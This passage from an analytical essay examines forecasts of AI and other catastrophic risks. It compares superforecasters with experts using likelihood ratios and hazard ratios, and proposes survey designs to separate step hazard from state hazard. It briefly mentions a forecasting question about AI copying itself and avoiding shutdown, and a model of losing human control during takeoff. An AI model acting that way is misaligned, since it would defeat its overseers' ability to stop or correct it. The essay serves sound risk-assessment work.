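If there is no catastrophe by 2030, someone who started with even odds between the superforecasters and the experts should be about 50.1% confident in the superforecasters. Reaching odds of twenty to one would take about 880 independent outcomes of this kind. The likelihood ratio in favour of the superforecasters would be only 1.045 if there were no catastrophe by 2050 and 1.11 if there were none by 2100, which would raise that confidence from 50% to about 53%. A catastrophe by 2030 would favour the experts by 35 to 1, but neither group expects one.

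The shape of yearly risk over time is just as hard to test. If yearly risk were constant, the AI experts' total of 12% by 2100 would imply a 1.3% risk by 2030, compared with the 0.35% they forecast. If no catastrophe happens by 2030, that would favour their forecast, in which yearly risk rises and then falls, over constant risk by a factor of only 1.01.

Intermediate events could be more useful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a 2023 study of sceptics and concerned forecasters that compared questions resolving by 2030. On average, the answer to the question about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown should close about 5% of the gap between the groups (1.2 of 22.7 percentage points). At least half of the participants in each group had a question that was 5–10% as informative as being told whether AI would cause an existential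 catastrophe. These gains are small, but much larger than the gain from the absence of a catastrophe alone.

Only the tournament's short-range questions have answers so far. The Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

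The groups did differ by subject. Both underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more. The table lists the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes of three language model tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
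| Best score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but the same burst of progress lies behind all four. Treating them as a single event and taking the geometric average of the four ratios gives a little under 3 to 1. That is still far stronger evidence than the 1.003 from a quiet 2030. But it concerns how fast AI improves, and someone could predict that correctly and still be wrong about the danger.

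The superforecasters came closer than the experts on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. They forecast that 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would be captured from the air and the experts forecast 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

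The institute also tested whether short-range accuracy correlated with forecasts of long-term risk. All the correlations were close to zero and none was significant. The 2025 check therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's view of existential risk or the shape of its forecasts.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and another that extends the current trend. Part of the reason is that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. For yearly risk, the no-change rule means a constant hazard. We have no evidence that forecasters become more accurate by predicting rising, falling or stepwise risk instead, although three years of results are weak evidence about forecasts that span decades.

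More questions will resolve at the end of 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%, so the result will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one if he doesn't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, because nobody can check a forecaster's calibration on AGI itself. The review treats inferring long-range accuracy from such track records as an unsolved problem.

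### The case for using the shapes anyway

Even if outcomes can't show which shape is right, assuming a constant risk still means choosing a shape. For AI, that choice conflicts with the reasons many forecasters gave, which depended on when AGI would arrive. Governments have to decide when to spend money on protection, and these forecasts are the only structured evidence of what informed people believe about timing.

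The forecasts are more useful when we compare the same people's answers about different dangers. If the question format alone produced the rises and falls, yearly risk would follow much the same pattern for every danger. The yearly risk implied by the superforecasters' answers was nearly level for asteroids and nuclear catastrophe but rose steeply for AI. Dividing the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe by that of a nuclear one removes the effect of habits that influence both answers equally.

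| Hazard of AI catastrophe divided by hazard of nuclear catastrophe | 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| AI experts, compared with experts outside nuclear risk | 0.25 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The second row uses the nuclear forecasts of the experts on other subjects, who probably include many of the AI specialists. In both rows the ratio rises sharply after 2030 but no longer falls after 2050, when the experts' ratio is level to within 1%. On this comparison, the humps in the AI catastrophe forecasts look like steps.

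That result assumes forecasters didn't expect nuclear war to become less likely after 2050. If they did, the division hides that expected fall and adds a false rise to AI risk. I can't rule this out from medians. The rise after 2030 remains either way, so it is the best-supported feature in the table. The fall in the biosecurity experts' pandemic forecasts also holds up in a similar test, since their hazard for engineered pandemics drops by more than half relative to natural ones after 2050. It deserves less weight because there were only 14 experts.

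### Questions that would separate the shapes

Analysts could learn more from forecasters' individual answers without asking new questions. Besides taking the median of each person's hazards, they could report what share of the group has a hazard path that at least doubles, at least halves, or does neither. This would distinguish a group that agrees risk will rise and then fall from one in which some people expect a rise and others a fall. It would also reveal incoherent answers. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar in LEAP, computing AI's share of total risk for each respondent before taking the median.

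Individual forecasts matter most when the probabilities are small. titotal describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. A median is a poor summary of a group that divided. Where the individual answers are public, readers can check whether the people with the highest near-term forecasts also give the highest forecasts for 2100.

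Forecasts for more dates would separate paths that match at 2030, 2050 and 2100. In the invented paths for AI extinction, a forecast for 2070 distinguishes the temporary danger (0.38%) from the other two (0.17% and 0.12%), and a forecast for 2200 separates all three. A forecast for 2040 would distinguish the step from the climb in theory, but the answers would be 0.0002% and 0.0076%, and few people can estimate a probability that small to within a factor of ten. Late dates would therefore work better for extinction, and dates such as 2035 and 2040 for larger risks. Organisers could also ask different people about different dates, which would make it harder for forecasters to fill in a series of numbers that feels comfortable.

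Payment can distort the answers too. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) treats forecasters as self-interested and distinguishes events with a scheduled date from events that can happen at any time. A catastrophe can happen at any time, so a question about one resolves early only if it happens. A forecaster who correctly predicts that it won't must wait until the deadline for any reward. Using one payment rule for all dates, which the XPT did not do, would also rule out the reward as the cause of a kink at 2030.

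Forecasters could be asked directly, "If no AI catastrophe has happened by the end of 2050, how likely is one by the end of 2100?" This would avoid the subtraction that people seem to do badly. The superforecasters' existing forecasts imply 1.4%, and the AI experts' imply 7.4%. If the superforecasters answered 3% when asked directly, their yearly risk after 2050 would be about 0.061%, and it would rise over time instead of falling. That would show that the fall in their existing forecasts came from adding too little risk for the last fifty years. If they answered 1.4%, it would look more like they believe the risk falls.

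People might neglect the length of the period in this question too. Organisers could check by asking half of the forecasters about 2051 to 2075 and the other half about 2051 to 2100. If both halves gave the same answer, neither answer would be a good guide to yearly risk.

Splitting the same question into two versions could separate step risk from state risk. The first would ask forecasters to assume that AGI arrived in 2040 and no catastrophe had followed by 2050. The second would ask them to assume that AGI hadn't arrived by 2050. A forecaster who expects a single dangerous transition should give a low answer to the first version and a much higher one to the second. A forecaster who thinks AGI stays dangerous should give a high answer to the first. The survey after the XPT asked people to assume AGI "by 2070". That left the date open and made the answers hard to convert into yearly risk,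 a problem that naming the year would fix.

Forecasts for different scenarios are useful only if each scenario has a weight. LEAP's predicted vote shares can't be used as weights, so each panelist would have to give a probability for each scenario.

Forecasts by date, however many dates they cover, also cannot separate the two hazards that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses to model the loss of human control over AI. State hazard builds up each month that a model of a given capability exists. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, so in this usage it recurs each time developers advance the frontier. Pausing development stops step hazard during the pause, but state hazard continues to build up.

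The paper takes a 75% chance of losing control during a full-speed takeoff from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That is a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.25) = 1.386. If all of it were step hazard, a pause at the start would keep the risk near zero while it lasted. If all of it were state hazard, a pause would only give researchers time to make existing models safer. The paper notes that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

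Questions about calendar dates can't separate these cases, because forecasters answer them assuming AI development goes as they expect. Organisers could ask for the chance of catastrophe by 2040 if nobody trains a more capable model after 2030, and for the chance if development continues at full speed. The answer with the pause would measure how much of the danger forecasters attribute to models that exist by 2030, and the difference between the two answers would measure how much they attribute to later ones.
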